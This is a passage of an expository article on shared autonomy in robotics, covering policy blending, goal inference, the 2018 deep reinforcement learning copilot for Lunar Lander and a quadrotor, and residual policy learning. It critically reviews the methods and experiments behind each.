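# Shared autonomy learned by deep reinforcement learning in simulation

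## How control is shared and what is tuned by hand

In shared autonomy, a person and a computer program control one device together during a task. The device can be a wheelchair, a car, a drone, a robot arm or a cursor on a screen. The person gives commands, the program reads them along with the device's sensors, and both influence how the device moves. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, trace assistance for remotely operated arms back to 1963 and the handling of radioactive material.

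Every shared autonomy system has a rule, which roboticists call arbitration, that turns the user's command and the machine's proposal into one action. Engineers have usually written this rule by hand, but a neural network can instead learn it by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The designer still decides some parts of the system when the network learns the rule.

### Two kinds of mode switch

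A person with little use of their arms may use a joystick to operate a robot arm with six joints and a gripper. The stick tilts along two axes, but the arm has seven motions to control: three that place the hand, three that turn it, and one that opens and closes the gripper. Two axes can command only two motions at a time, so the designer splits the seven into at least four groups, called modes, and the user presses a button to switch between them. Pushing the stick left might slide the hand left in one mode and roll the wrist in another.

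Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time these changes take. Their joystick also twists, which gives it a third axis, so three modes are enough, one for moving the hand, one for the wrist and one for the fingers. They first interviewed three people who use such an arm, the Kinova JACO, at home every day. All three had trouble changing modes. They found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and they often gave up on tasks such as eating and left them to a caregiver. Then six able-bodied people used a related model to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of the task time changing modes. A single change took between one and about three seconds, depending on the modes involved, and people did not get significantly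 quicker over half an hour and more than a hundred changes.

Herlant and colleagues counted every joystick pause before and after a change as switching time. People presumably spent some of that 17.4% working out their next movement, which they would have done anyway, so a perfect switching aid would probably save less. But the daily users complained about concentration as much as about time.

As a remedy, they tried having the computer switch modes. They used a much simpler task, in which a dot on a screen moves horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other, and computed which mode the fastest route to the goal uses at each point on the map. When the dot entered a new region, the program switched to that region's mode. Thirteen people tried this and preferred it to switching by hand, but they were no faster with it, which makes sense because people without help were already in the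 time-optimal mode between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the map. The method also needs a known goal, and the route computation grows so quickly with the number of dimensions that it is hard to extend to a full arm.

The other kind of mode switch changes who is in control. For example, the user steers the hand toward a cup, and once the hand is within a set distance, the program takes over and completes the grasp. Someone has to choose that distance. The stick's movements keep the same meaning, but they have no effect while the program is in control. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, object that such handovers are typically abrupt and can disorient the user.

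*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), describes designs in which the user and the machine control different parts of the motion at the same time (the user places the hand while the machine turns it), and designs that continuously mix their commands.

### Policy blending

The continuous mix has a standard form. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, call it policy blending:

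a = (1 − γ)u + γr

Here u is the user's command, r is the machine's proposal and a is what the device does. The blending weight γ runs from 0, where the user's command goes through unchanged, to 1, where only the machine's proposal counts. Many older methods are special cases of this formula. In a takeover near the cup, γ jumps from 0 to 1, and for a helper that never fully takes charge, γ is capped below 1. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, still describes linear blending as a common starting point for such designs.

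The formula is simple because the hard decisions lie in choosing r and γ. In *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), the program starts with a list of candidate goals, such as the objects on a table that the robot could grasp, and picks the most likely one given the user's motion so far. This estimate depends on a cost function for trajectories, which the designer must also choose. If the user's path so far would be a high-cost way to reach a bottle, for example, the program lowers that bottle's probability. The proposal r is then the next step toward the most likely goal.

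For γ the designer needs a measure of confidence and a curve. In an experiment that Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) describe in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, the confidence was

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the user's arm configuration to the predicted target and D is a constant. At distance D or beyond, the confidence is 0; at half of D it is 0.5. They drew two curves from c to γ. The "timid" one rises with the confidence and levels off before the machine has full control. The "aggressive" one hands control to the machine as soon as c passes a threshold. So the candidate goals, the constant D, the threshold and the shape of the curve all come from the designer. And c measures closeness, which is not the same as being right: a user whose hand passes near the wrong object drives the confidence up.

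In an experiment by Dragan and colleagues, eight students moved a two-armed robot with their own body movements and had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the trials the program had the right target. In the other half it predicted whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds to a task on average. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid mode overall, but predictions were wrong half the time by design, so this average is of little use. The researchers estimated from the same data that the aggressive mode would be faster if fewer than 16% of predictions were wrong. I would not rely on the exact number, because only eight people took part and each did every combination once. It would also be hard to apply, since no designer knows how often predictions will be wrong in a new user's kitchen.

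The students mostly preferred whichever mode let them finish faster. On hard tasks, they favoured the aggressive mode when the prediction was right and the timid mode when it was wrong. On easy tasks with a right prediction, they split about evenly, and some chose the slower mode because they felt more in control. Dragan and colleagues concluded that the weight must depend on the task, the prediction and the person, which is hard to achieve with a single curve set in advance.

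### When the average is wrong

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The user steers left by 1, the machine's proposed command is to steer right by 1, and either would be safe. With left as −1 and right as +1, the formula gives a = 2γ − 1, so at γ = 0.5 the device drives straight into the obstacle. If clearing the obstacle takes a command of at least 0.5 to either side, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. Below that range, blending only weakens a turn the user was already making, and above it, blending overrides the user's safe choice.

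Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, gives the general argument, and it also shows when averaging is correct. Suppose the action should lie near the user's command, with a tolerance in the form of a bell curve of variance v₁, and near the machine's plan, with variance v₂. The action that fits both curves best is

a = (v₂u + v₁r) / (v₁ + v₂)

This is policy blending with γ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂), which gives the machine more weight when the tie to the user is looser. The derivation works only if each curve has a single peak, but at the obstacle the machine's curve should have two, one for each safe side. Blending keeps only the higher peak, so it can't help the user pass on the left.

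A better guess at the user's goal does not fix this, because both routes may lead to the same goal. Trautman adds that designs can count the user's input twice if they first shift the machine's plan toward the predicted goal and then average that plan with the input. Trautman instead proposes considering several routes and using the user's own motion to raise the probability of the nearby ones, so that the machine would go left with the user. Trautman proves that averaging can fail, but ran no experiments to show how often it does in practice.

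In a test of a recent robot arm controller by Genua and colleagues, twenty people used a game controller to pick items out of a container. The program combined their gaze and stick movements into a probability for each of six known objects. From these probabilities it computed the entropy H, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty and 0 means certainty. An optimizer then chose a motion that avoided obstacles and balanced closeness to the user's commanded position, with weight H, against closeness to the objects, with weight 1 − H. The controller cut retrieval time by at least 61% compared with two distance-based methods.

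Yet with their parameter values and no active constraints, that cost is lowest at H times the user's position plus 1 − H times the probability-weighted average of the objects' positions. This is again policy blending, with γ = 1 − H. When two of the six objects are equally likely and the other four have probability zero, H is 0.39, so γ is 0.61, and the pull is toward the empty spot midway between the two. The retrieval times suggest that gaze usually identifies the intended object before this does much harm. The design no longer has a confidence threshold, but it still needs the list of objects, and Genua and colleagues set its remaining parameters by experiment.

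### The goal as a hidden part of the state

A program that waits until it is confident of the user's goal may not help until the user has almost reached it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) reports that in a feeding task such a program assisted only 31% of the time. The paper's own approach comes from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), which removed the step of settling on one goal.

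They treat the user's goal as a part of the world's state that the machine cannot observe. The full state is a pair (s, g). The first part, s, covers what sensors can measure, such as the position of the arm. The second, g, is the goal, which stays fixed during the task. The machine holds a probability b(g) for each candidate goal, and every command u from the user is evidence about it:

new b(g) ∝ b(g) · P(u | s, g)

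Suppose a table holds two cups, and the program starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user wants the left one. A user who wants the left cup pushes left 80% of the time, and a user who wants the right cup pushes left 30% of the time, perhaps to avoid an obstacle. One push to the left raises the left cup's probability to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. This kind of problem, in which the program can't observe the user's goal directly, is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

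Finding the best action in such a process is intractable here, so Javdani and colleagues approximate it with hindsight optimization. For each goal, the program computes the cost still to come if that goal became known right after the next action. It averages these costs, weighted by b(g), and takes the action with the lowest average. If both cups stand at the far end of the table, moving forward has a low cost for both, so the machine can help before it is clear which cup the user wants. Unlike averaging commands, averaging costs keeps the program from choosing to drive into an obstacle, as long as the costs include collisions. A collision then has a high cost whatever the goal.

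In a user study, people finished faster and gave less input with the learned method than with a standard method that predicts the user's goal and then blends the user's input with autonomous control. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and keeping control.

Before the user touches the stick, the program must have the set of possible goals, a model of user behaviour (the P(u | s, g) in the formula above), and the dynamics, meaning how the device responds to each action. Without the dynamics, it cannot compute the cost still to come. Javdani and colleagues get their user model by assuming that people roughly minimize a cost, with random deviations.

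*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) questions all three assumptions. An accurate model of the dynamics can be harder to obtain than a good way of doing the task. A fixed list of goals does not suit a goal that is easy to judge but hard to specify, such as landing a drone in a good place. People's errors are also often systematic rather than random. If a pilot always brakes too late, a program that treats the late braking as a sign of intent will infer the wrong goal.

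### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning offers a way around some of this. A learning program acts, sees what happens, and gets a number that rates the result. The terms are easiest to follow with a drone that has to land on a pad. The state is the drone's position, speed and tilt. An action is a setting of the motors. The reward is the number that arrives after each step, for example 100 for a safe landing, −100 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the flight, usually with later rewards counting for less:

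return = R₁ + βR₂ + β²R₃ + …

with a discount factor β a little below 1. A policy is a function from what the machine observes to what it does, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Many methods get there through a value function. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the drone takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. For the best policy, the values at one step must agree with those at the next:

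Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + β · max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Q-learning begins with arbitrary values and keeps adjusting the left side toward the right. With β = 0.9, the action that completes a safe landing comes to be worth 100, the right action one step earlier 90, and the one before that 81, so news of the landing spreads backward through the flight. A real drone has far too many states for a table of values. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network stands in for the table, or produces the actions directly.

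This procedure does not require the equations of flight. In most of their experiments, Reddy and colleagues also work without a list of goals. They append the user's command to the sensor readings, so the network chooses an action based on both. Through training, it can learn to use whatever the command reveals about what the user wants. The same method lets a network learn the blending weight.

Reinforcement learning usually takes more trials than most people would sit through, and an untrained policy acts more or less at random, which could damage a drone or injure a person wearing an exoskeleton. In a simulator, crashes do no harm, and many copies of the simulation can run at once, faster than real time.

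Sim-to-real transfer means using the finished policy on real hardware with real people. It can fail because the simulator is always somewhat wrong about masses, friction, delays and sensor noise, and the policy may come to depend on these errors. A common precaution is domain randomization, in which the designer picks a range for each parameter by hand and draws a new value from it for each training run. For example, a drone's weight might vary from 20% below to 20% above its nominal value. The policy then has to work across the whole range, which ideally includes the real drone's values. If the range is too wide, the policy tends to be cautious and not perform well on any particular drone.

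A simulator of the drone and its surroundings would be enough to train a drone that flies itself, but training an assistant also requires a simulated user. Half of the assistant's input is the user's command, and without a user there is no command and no hidden goal to serve. Recordings of people steering alone are only a partial substitute, since people steer differently once they have help. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) describes this as a feedback loop in which user behaviour depends on the arbitration and training changes the arbitration. Even with the dot on the screen, participants in the study by Herlant and colleagues learned where the automatic switches came and seemed to adjust their paths to get more of them.

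Designers write or train a surrogate pilot, a program that stands in for the human user during training, although a convincing one is hard to build. This brings back some of the modelling that learning was supposed to remove. The learning algorithm needs no formula for P(u | s, g), the probability of user input u given state s and goal g, but the surrogate pilot is itself a model of user behaviour, just as the simulator is a model of the dynamics. The policy therefore learns to help users who behave as its designer assumed.

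## The 2018 lunar lander and quadrotor copilot

Much of the later work on learned copilots builds on an algorithm that Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed at Berkeley to combine a human pilot with a robotic copilot. They presented it as a proof of concept at a robotics conference in June 2018, having tested it on a video game about landing a small spacecraft and on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Researchers still compare new methods with it. For example, *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison on the same game.

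In both tasks, the person has information that the copilot lacks. In the game Lunar Lander, the player sees two flags marking the landing site, which moves to a random place for each flight. The copilot receives the lander's position, speed and angle, but not the position of the flags. Flying alone, it can learn to avoid crashing, but it can reach the right site only by luck. Players without the copilot can see where to go but usually crash on the way.

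### The user's command as an observation

Reddy and colleagues add the user's command u to the state s, and the Q-learning network takes both as its input:

s̃ = (s, u)

In the game, s has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for the rate of rotation, and two that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The command u turns the main engine on or off and fires the left thruster, the right thruster or neither, which gives six possible commands. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

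No part of this network represents a goal, but it can learn from the reward alone some of what the hidden-goal methods compute with explicit probabilities. If flights in which the player presses left tend to end well when the lander moves left, the network learns to give moving left a higher value whenever the command is "left". Later copilots kept this idea. For example, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot-arm copilot that still takes the state and the user's command as its two inputs.

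The 2018 network receives only the current command. If a player presses left for two seconds and then lets go, the input no longer includes that command, even though it is good evidence of where the flags are. Reddy and colleagues found that a policy without memory worked better on their tasks, though they expected that inferring intent would generally require memory.

Reddy and colleagues also tried replacing the raw command with an inferred goal, which requires a list of possible goals. If a model of the user is also available, the program can compute the most probable goal from the commands so far. Otherwise, a second network can learn to predict the goal from recordings of the user. In simulation, both versions could beat the raw command, and the version with the user model did much better when that model was roughly right. They therefore recommend using a goal list and a user model whenever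 they are available. The method is more general without them but performs somewhat worse.

### General reward and feedback

The reward also has two parts:

R = R_general + R_feedback

The general reward covers what any user would want, and the designer writes it by hand. In the game, it penalizes speed and tilt at every step. The feedback is the task reward, which depends on what the particular user wants. It arrives once, at the end of a flight, and is a large positive number for landing at the right site or a large negative one for crashing or flying out of bounds. The algorithm needs only this number, not a formula for it, so in principle the user could press a button to mark a flight as a success or failure.

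The participants apparently never had to give this feedback themselves. The game can automatically detect whether the lander came down between the flags. In the drone test, a motion-tracking system checked the landing, and an experimenter pressed a button if the camera pointed at the right object. So the studies did not test how well the method works when users forget to press the button or change their minds about what counts as success.

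Splitting the reward reduces the number of flights a copilot needs with a person. A flight in the game can last 1,000 steps, and a single number at the end gives the copilot little to learn from. The general reward arrives at every step, so the copilot can first train in a simulator with nobody at the controls and learn most of what it needs about staying upright.

### Learning between flights

Q-learning suits this setting because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best action from flights in which something else chose the actions, and here the person's commands influence many of those choices. Reddy and colleagues point out that popular on-policy methods, which learn from the actions of their own current policy, give no guarantee about how often the copilot would ignore the user. People steer by watching what their commands do, so if the lander often does something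 else, their commands get worse and the copilot has worse information.

During a flight, the program stores each step in a memory: the input s̃, the action a, the reward R and the next input s̃′. When the flight is over, it draws random batches from this memory and moves each Q(s̃, a) toward the target

y = R + β · Q̂(s̃′, a*)

Here β is the discount factor, and a* is the action with the highest value at s̃′ under the current network. Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which the program replaces periodically so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment. Using one network to choose a* and another to evaluate it also reduces Q-learning's usual tendency to overestimate values.

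Standard deep Q-learning updates the network after every step. With a person at the keyboard, this could make the game lag and disturb their control, so Reddy and colleagues update it only between flights.

The next input s̃′ contains the user's next command, so the learning algorithm treats the user as part of the environment, like gravity. Unlike gravity, users change their behaviour in response to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues list this co-adaptation among the open problems.

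### Choosing the action

A plain Q-learning program would now take the action with the highest value, which could override the user at almost every step. Reddy and colleagues instead rule out the poor actions and take whichever remaining one is closest to the user's command. They first subtract the lowest value from all the others:

Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min Q

An action is allowed if

Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′max

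where Q′max is the highest of the Q′ values. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance. It runs the other way from the blending weight γ: at α = 0 the copilot alone decides, and at α = 1 the user does. In the game, closeness is the number of settings (steering and main engine) on which two actions agree.

Suppose the lander is falling fast and the six actions have the values −10, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 10. Subtracting the lowest value, −10, from each gives a maximum, Q′max, of 20. The threshold is then 20 at α = 0, 8 at α = 0.6 and 0 at α = 1.

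| Action | Q | Q′ | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine only | 10 | 20 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Main engine and left thruster | 6 | 16 | – | allowed | allowed |
| Main engine and right thruster | 2 | 12 | – | allowed | allowed |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | – | allowed | allowed |
| Left thruster only | −4 | 6 | – | – | allowed |
| Right thruster only | −10 | 0 | – | – | allowed |

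Suppose the player presses "left thruster only". At α = 0, the copilot fires the main engine without steering, as it would for any other command. At α = 0.6, the player's command is below the threshold, so it isn't allowed. Two allowed actions each match it on one setting. Firing the main engine along with the left thruster keeps the steering, and doing nothing keeps the main engine off. The formula ranks them as equally close to the command, although adding the main engine is surely nearer to what the player wants. At α = 1, every action is allowed, so the copilot always carries out the player's command.

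Without the subtraction, the rule would fail whenever all the values were negative. If the best action were worth −10, the threshold at α = 0.6 would be −4, and no action would reach it.

Unlike policy blending, this rule never averages two commands. With an obstacle straight ahead, left and right both have high values and going straight has a low one, so a user who steers left goes left. This depends on the network having learned accurate values for both sides.

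Shifting all the values equally or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the rule's result. Reddy and colleagues chose the rule for this property, which is convenient because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. But the rule therefore treats a harmless moment like a dangerous one. If the six values above were squeezed into the range from 99 to 100, in the same proportions, the copilot would still block "left thruster only" at α = 0.6, although the command would now reduce the return by less than 1%. Whether the player's command passes can also depend on an action that nobody proposed. If "right thruster only" were a disaster worth −100, then Q′ for "left thruster only" would be 96 out of 110, and the copilot would let it through.

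In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021), Tan, Koleczek and colleagues report a result that fits the harmless case. They reran the algorithm with a simulated pilot that fires a side thruster when the lander is off to one side of the site and does nothing when the lander is above it. At α = 0.7, the copilot made interventions they considered unnecessary in the middle area, where the pilot was doing nothing. They also object that α is a black-box setting and that each new task needs its own measure of closeness.

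Their alternative subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward each time the copilot overrides the user. In almost all of their simulated tests, this earned higher returns than the 2018 rule for the same amount of intervention. But the right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, so someone still has to tune it. In another version, the designer sets a target share of steps on which the copilot may intervene, such as 10%, and the program adjusts the penalty to meet it. This is much easier to explain to a user, but the copilot kept intervening often even when the target was very low.

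The 2018 rule also has to compare the values of separate actions, which is awkward for a device with continuous controls. The copilot in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) instead adds a continuous correction to the user's command.

### The laggy, noisy and sensor pilots

Before asking people to play, Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot with surrogate pilots. They trained a good pilot by ordinary deep Q-learning, giving it the position of the landing site, and then made two impaired versions of it. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step. The game runs at 50 steps per second, so this pilot makes a new decision about every 0.13 seconds on average, but sometimes it gets stuck for much longer. The noisy pilot takes a random action 30% of the time, like someone who hits the wrong key.

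Reddy and colleagues wrote the sensor pilot by hand. It fires the side thruster that pushes the lander toward the site, never uses the main engine and ignores gravity. It always crashes when it flies alone, but its commands show which way the site lies. They suggest that some users may not be willing to do more than this pilot does.

| Pilot | Success alone | Crashes alone | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot | α |
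|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commands | – | – | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.0 |
| Sensor | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.650 | 0.2 |
| Laggy | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Unspoiled | 0.720 | 0.030 | – | – | – |

With the copilot, the laggy pilot's success rate nearly doubled, from 0.150 to 0.287, and its crash rate fell from 0.750 to 0.186. The pilot and copilot together did better than either alone, as Reddy and colleagues had set out to show. But the copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at getting the pilot to the goal. The success rate rose by only about a quarter as much as the crash rate fell, and it stayed far below the unimpaired pilot's 0.720. More than half of the flights with the copilot ended in neither a crash nor a landing at the right site, presumably because the lander came down somewhere else or ran out of time.

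The best tolerance also differed between pilots. In a separate test, α = 0 was best for the sensor pilot and about 0.5 was best for the other two. This makes sense because the sensor pilot's commands work very badly as actions, even though they are useful as signals. It also means that whoever sets α has to know roughly how good the user is.

The laggy and noisy pilots became a common test for later copilots. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) uses both, with corruption probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) tests a copilot based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into plausible actions. This copilot landed successfully on 92% of flights with a laggy pilot and 75% with a noisy one. The paper's own method, which also decides when to intervene, reached 100% and 83%. The set-ups differ from the one in 2018, so these figures don't measure progress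 exactly, but the gap from the 2018 results is very large.

Both of these pilots are experts with random faults, though. Reddy and colleagues had argued that older methods fail because people's errors are often systematic. Only the sensor pilot has a systematic error, and in the table above, the copilot helped this pilot least in reaching the goal.

### Does a copilot fit only its own pilot?

Reddy and colleagues expected each copilot to adapt to the pilot it trained with. To check, they trained one copilot with each kind of pilot, then tested every combination for 100 flights. The table below shows the success rates, with a row for each test pilot and a column for each copilot's training pilot.

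| Test pilot | Trained with no commands | Trained with sensor | Trained with laggy | Trained with noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commands | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Sensor | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Laggy | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Noisy | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The sensor pilot's results support their expectation, but the laggy and noisy pilots' results do not. The sensor pilot reached 0.46 with its own copilot and at most 0.10 with any other. The noisy pilot did about equally well with three of the four copilots, and the laggy pilot did best with the noisy pilot's copilot. With 100 flights per entry, the standard error of a rate near 0.3 is almost 0.05, so the differences in the laggy pilot's row could easily be due to chance.

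The sensor pilot's copilot also did about as well with the laggy and noisy pilots as the copilots trained with those pilots did, so it would be the best choice in this table for an unknown user. This may be because its training pilot could not fly, so the copilot had to learn to fly and to read the commands mainly as directions, but that is a guess from a small experiment. The 0.46 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.060 that the same pairing reached in the main experiment. Reddy and colleagues adjusted the task reward to suit the sensor pilot when they compared values of α, and they may have kept that reward here.

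They concluded from the first column that a designer could save people's time by training the copilot alone first, because a copilot trained without a pilot helped the laggy pilot about as well as the laggy pilot's own copilot did. But with the same copilot, the noisy pilot reached only 0.04, well below the 0.150 it reached alone in the main experiment. Fine-tuning with the actual user is therefore an important part of the method.

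*Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) raises more doubt about how well the method transfers to other users and environments. It reran the method on simulated drone landings, with a larger network than the original. Training failed to converge in randomly generated environments, so the researchers had to train and test the copilot in the same arena. The average landing error across three kinds of simulated user was 0.33 m, compared with 0.08 m for the researchers' own method. The copilot did poorly with their own simulated user, which approaches the platform before descending, whereas the 2018 surrogates head straight for the goal. The size of the gap deserves some caution, because the researchers were comparing a rival method with their own and had to reduce the user's commands to 27 discrete actions to fit it.

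### Twelve people play the game

Twelve people (eleven men and one woman, average age 24) then played Lunar Lander. After 20 practice flights, they flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, in an order that varied between participants so that practice would not favour either condition. Each flight lasted at most 20 seconds, so participants played for no more than ten minutes in each condition.

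The copilot trained first without a pilot and then on data from the participant. Reddy and colleagues chose α = 0.6 by judgement, to match the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player. They gave the lander sturdier legs because the original game was too hard for people.

Every participant had significantly fewer crashes and significantly more successful landings with the copilot than alone. Participants tended to drop suddenly and then struggle to correct their course when flying alone, but they descended smoothly with the copilot. They found it helpful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it stabilized the lander too aggressively at the expense of slowing its descent.

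The teams also reached the site more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. With no commands from a pilot, the simulated copilot crashed on 15.6% of flights and succeeded on 2.6%, so on more than 80% it did neither. A copilot with no information about where to land can be fairly safe while rarely reaching the site. A person brings the lander down to a particular spot, which is riskier, and at α = 0.6 the copilot lets many imperfect commands through.

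The study compared the player-copilot team only with the player alone and the copilot alone. It therefore shows that the copilot helps, but not that learned arbitration helps more than, for example, policy blending with a well-chosen weight. It also did not measure how the assistance affects a player's own skill. Srivastava and colleagues examined this in the same game, using simulated students trained by reinforcement learning. Students who practised with a method designed for teaching later flew better alone than those who practised with the 2018 copilot, while the two groups flew about equally well with assistance. The concern is that learners may credit their own bad commands for good results that the copilot produced. These simulations do not show whether ten minutes with a copilot has this effect on people.

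### The drone and its simulator

The test on real hardware used a Parrot AR-Drone 2 indoors. The person had 30 seconds to land on a small square pad with the drone's camera pointing at one of four things: a red chair, a gray chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door. They could see only through the drone's camera, which made it easy to aim the camera but hard to find the pad. The copilot received the pad's position relative to the drone from a motion-tracking system, but no information about which object the person had to face. It chose from 18 actions, which combine six movements (left, right, forward, back, down and hover) with turning clockwise, turning counterclockwise or not turning.

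The copilot first trained in a simulator, again without a pilot. The simulated drone was a point mass with no outside forces. It carried out velocity commands without noise, and its sensors made no errors. For each flight, the simulator drew a random target direction for the camera and left it out of the copilot's input. The copilot then continued to learn from data collected while the participant flew the real drone.

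A point mass is a crude model of a quadrotor, which has to tilt to accelerate and stirs up the air near the ground. It was good enough here, probably because the copilot only had to choose directions of movement, the tracking system supplied accurate positions, and fine-tuning could correct some of the remaining errors. Reddy and colleagues call the amount of training data the major weakness of their method. They also note that for many applications it is difficult to build an accurate simulator or to write a general reward from which the copilot can learn enough without a user.

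Four people took part, three men and one woman. They had two practice flights, then flew 20 times in each condition. They rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot, with significantly more successes and fewer crashes. A crash meant landing off the pad or flying out of bounds. As in the game, the human-copilot teams both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. With so few participants, Reddy and colleagues describe the evidence as mainly anecdotal.

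### A switch on the keyboard

A bigger problem with treating the drone test as evidence for learned arbitration is that Reddy and colleagues set α to 0 when the person was not pressing any key and to 1 otherwise. Under their selection rule, α = 1 lets every command through, so the copilot had no influence while the person held a key and full control when the person let go.

This is a mode switch that the designers set by hand. The network had learned how to fly to the pad, but it did not determine when to take over or how far to change a command. The participants decided that through the controls. They sensibly turned the drone first, until the camera faced the right object, then left the rest to the copilot. The switch may also help explain why the teams crashed more often than the copilot alone, because the copilot could not stop a person from flying out of bounds or coming down beside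 the pad.

It also leaves little for the copilot to infer. The copilot flew only when the person was pressing nothing, so it could learn nothing else from the current command. It could still get the direction the person had chosen from the drone's angle, which is part of the state, and a copilot that flew to the pad without turning would have served these users well.

The lander study also set α to 0 when no key was pressed, but to only 0.6 when one was, so the learned values could still overrule the player. The experimenters added a "do nothing" key because a player may want to let the lander fall, and without that key the copilot would have taken over at that moment. The game is therefore a better test than the drone of whether a network can learn to share control. On the drone, an ordinary autopilot that flies to the pad whenever the user releases the keys might have done just as well,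 but the study did not test one.

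## A copilot that learns the smallest safe correction

The 2018 copilot needs a short list of actions, feedback on each flight and further training with each user. Schaff and Walter's *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* presented a method in July 2020 that needs none of these. Their copilot adds a correction to the user's command, and training makes the correction as small as possible while keeping the vehicle acceptably safe.

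Schaff and Walter adapted residual policy learning, a way of improving a robot controller that already works fairly well. The controller proposes an action, and a network learns what to add to it. Schaff and Walter replaced the controller with a person. *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, credits Johannink and colleagues with using residual policy learning on a real assembly task, where a network corrected a conventional feedback controller.

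### A command plus a correction

The vehicle executes

a = u + δ

where u is the user's command and δ is the residual action, which the network computes from the state s and from u. In their version of Lunar Lander, u and δ each consist of two numbers, one for vertical and one for sideways thrust. If a player who is falling fast asks for 0.2 from the main engine and the network adds 0.5, the engine runs at 0.7. A residual of zero means yielding to the user.

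Policy blending is a special case in which the residual added to the user's command u is γ(r − u), since (1 − γ)u + γr = u + γ(r − u). Here a network learns the whole correction, so the designer chooses neither r nor γ. Suppose again that an obstacle lies ahead, that clearing it takes a command of at least 0.5 to either side, and that the user steers left by only 0.3. The smallest safe correction is another 0.2 to the left. Blending with a proposal to go right would first move the command back toward the obstacle as γ increased from zero.

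Adding the copilot's action to the user's only makes sense if both control the same quantities. Schaff and Walter did this work at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, whose later overview, *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments*, lists this requirement as an assumption of the method.

### The constraint and its multiplier

The smallest possible correction is always zero, so the training also needs a reason to intervene. This comes from the general reward. In the lander game it penalizes crashing and flying out of bounds, with a small penalty for fuel, and further terms favour low speed and staying upright. Let J be the expected return from the general reward alone. The training problem is then

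minimize E[‖δ‖] subject to J > d

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the correction and d is a threshold that the designer sets.

The constraint applies to the average over many flights. If a safe flight earned 100, a crash earned −100 and the threshold d were 90, the copilot could crash on just under 5% of flights and still satisfy the constraint. The average also depends on who is flying, so a copilot that meets the threshold with its training pilot may miss it with someone else.

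To solve the problem, Schaff and Walter combine the objective and the constraint in a Lagrangian:

E[‖δ‖] + λ(d − J)

Training looks for the policy that minimizes this expression and, at the same time, for the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that maximizes it. Suppose d is 150 and the pilot gets a return of 50 when flying alone. At first the corrections are close to zero, so d − J is about 100, and the expression grows with λ. The program therefore raises λ step by step, which gives more weight to improving the return, even if that takes larger corrections. Once J passes 150, d − J is negative and λ falls again, so the policy can trim corrections that add little to safety. If all goes well, J settles near the threshold.

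In practice, the network minimizes a weighted sum in which the size of the correction has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the usual reinforcement learning loss has weight λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 they count equally, and at λ = 9 the reinforcement learning loss has 90% of the weight. The designer chooses a level of safety, and the program finds the λ that balances safety against interference. But if d is higher than any policy can reach with the given pilot, λ keeps rising until the size of the correction hardly matters.

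The training loop has four steps:

1. A surrogate pilot receives the state and gives a command u.
2. The copilot receives the state and u, and draws a correction δ from a bell curve whose mean and variance come from the network.
3. The simulator executes u + δ and returns the next state and the general reward.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the program updates the network and then λ.

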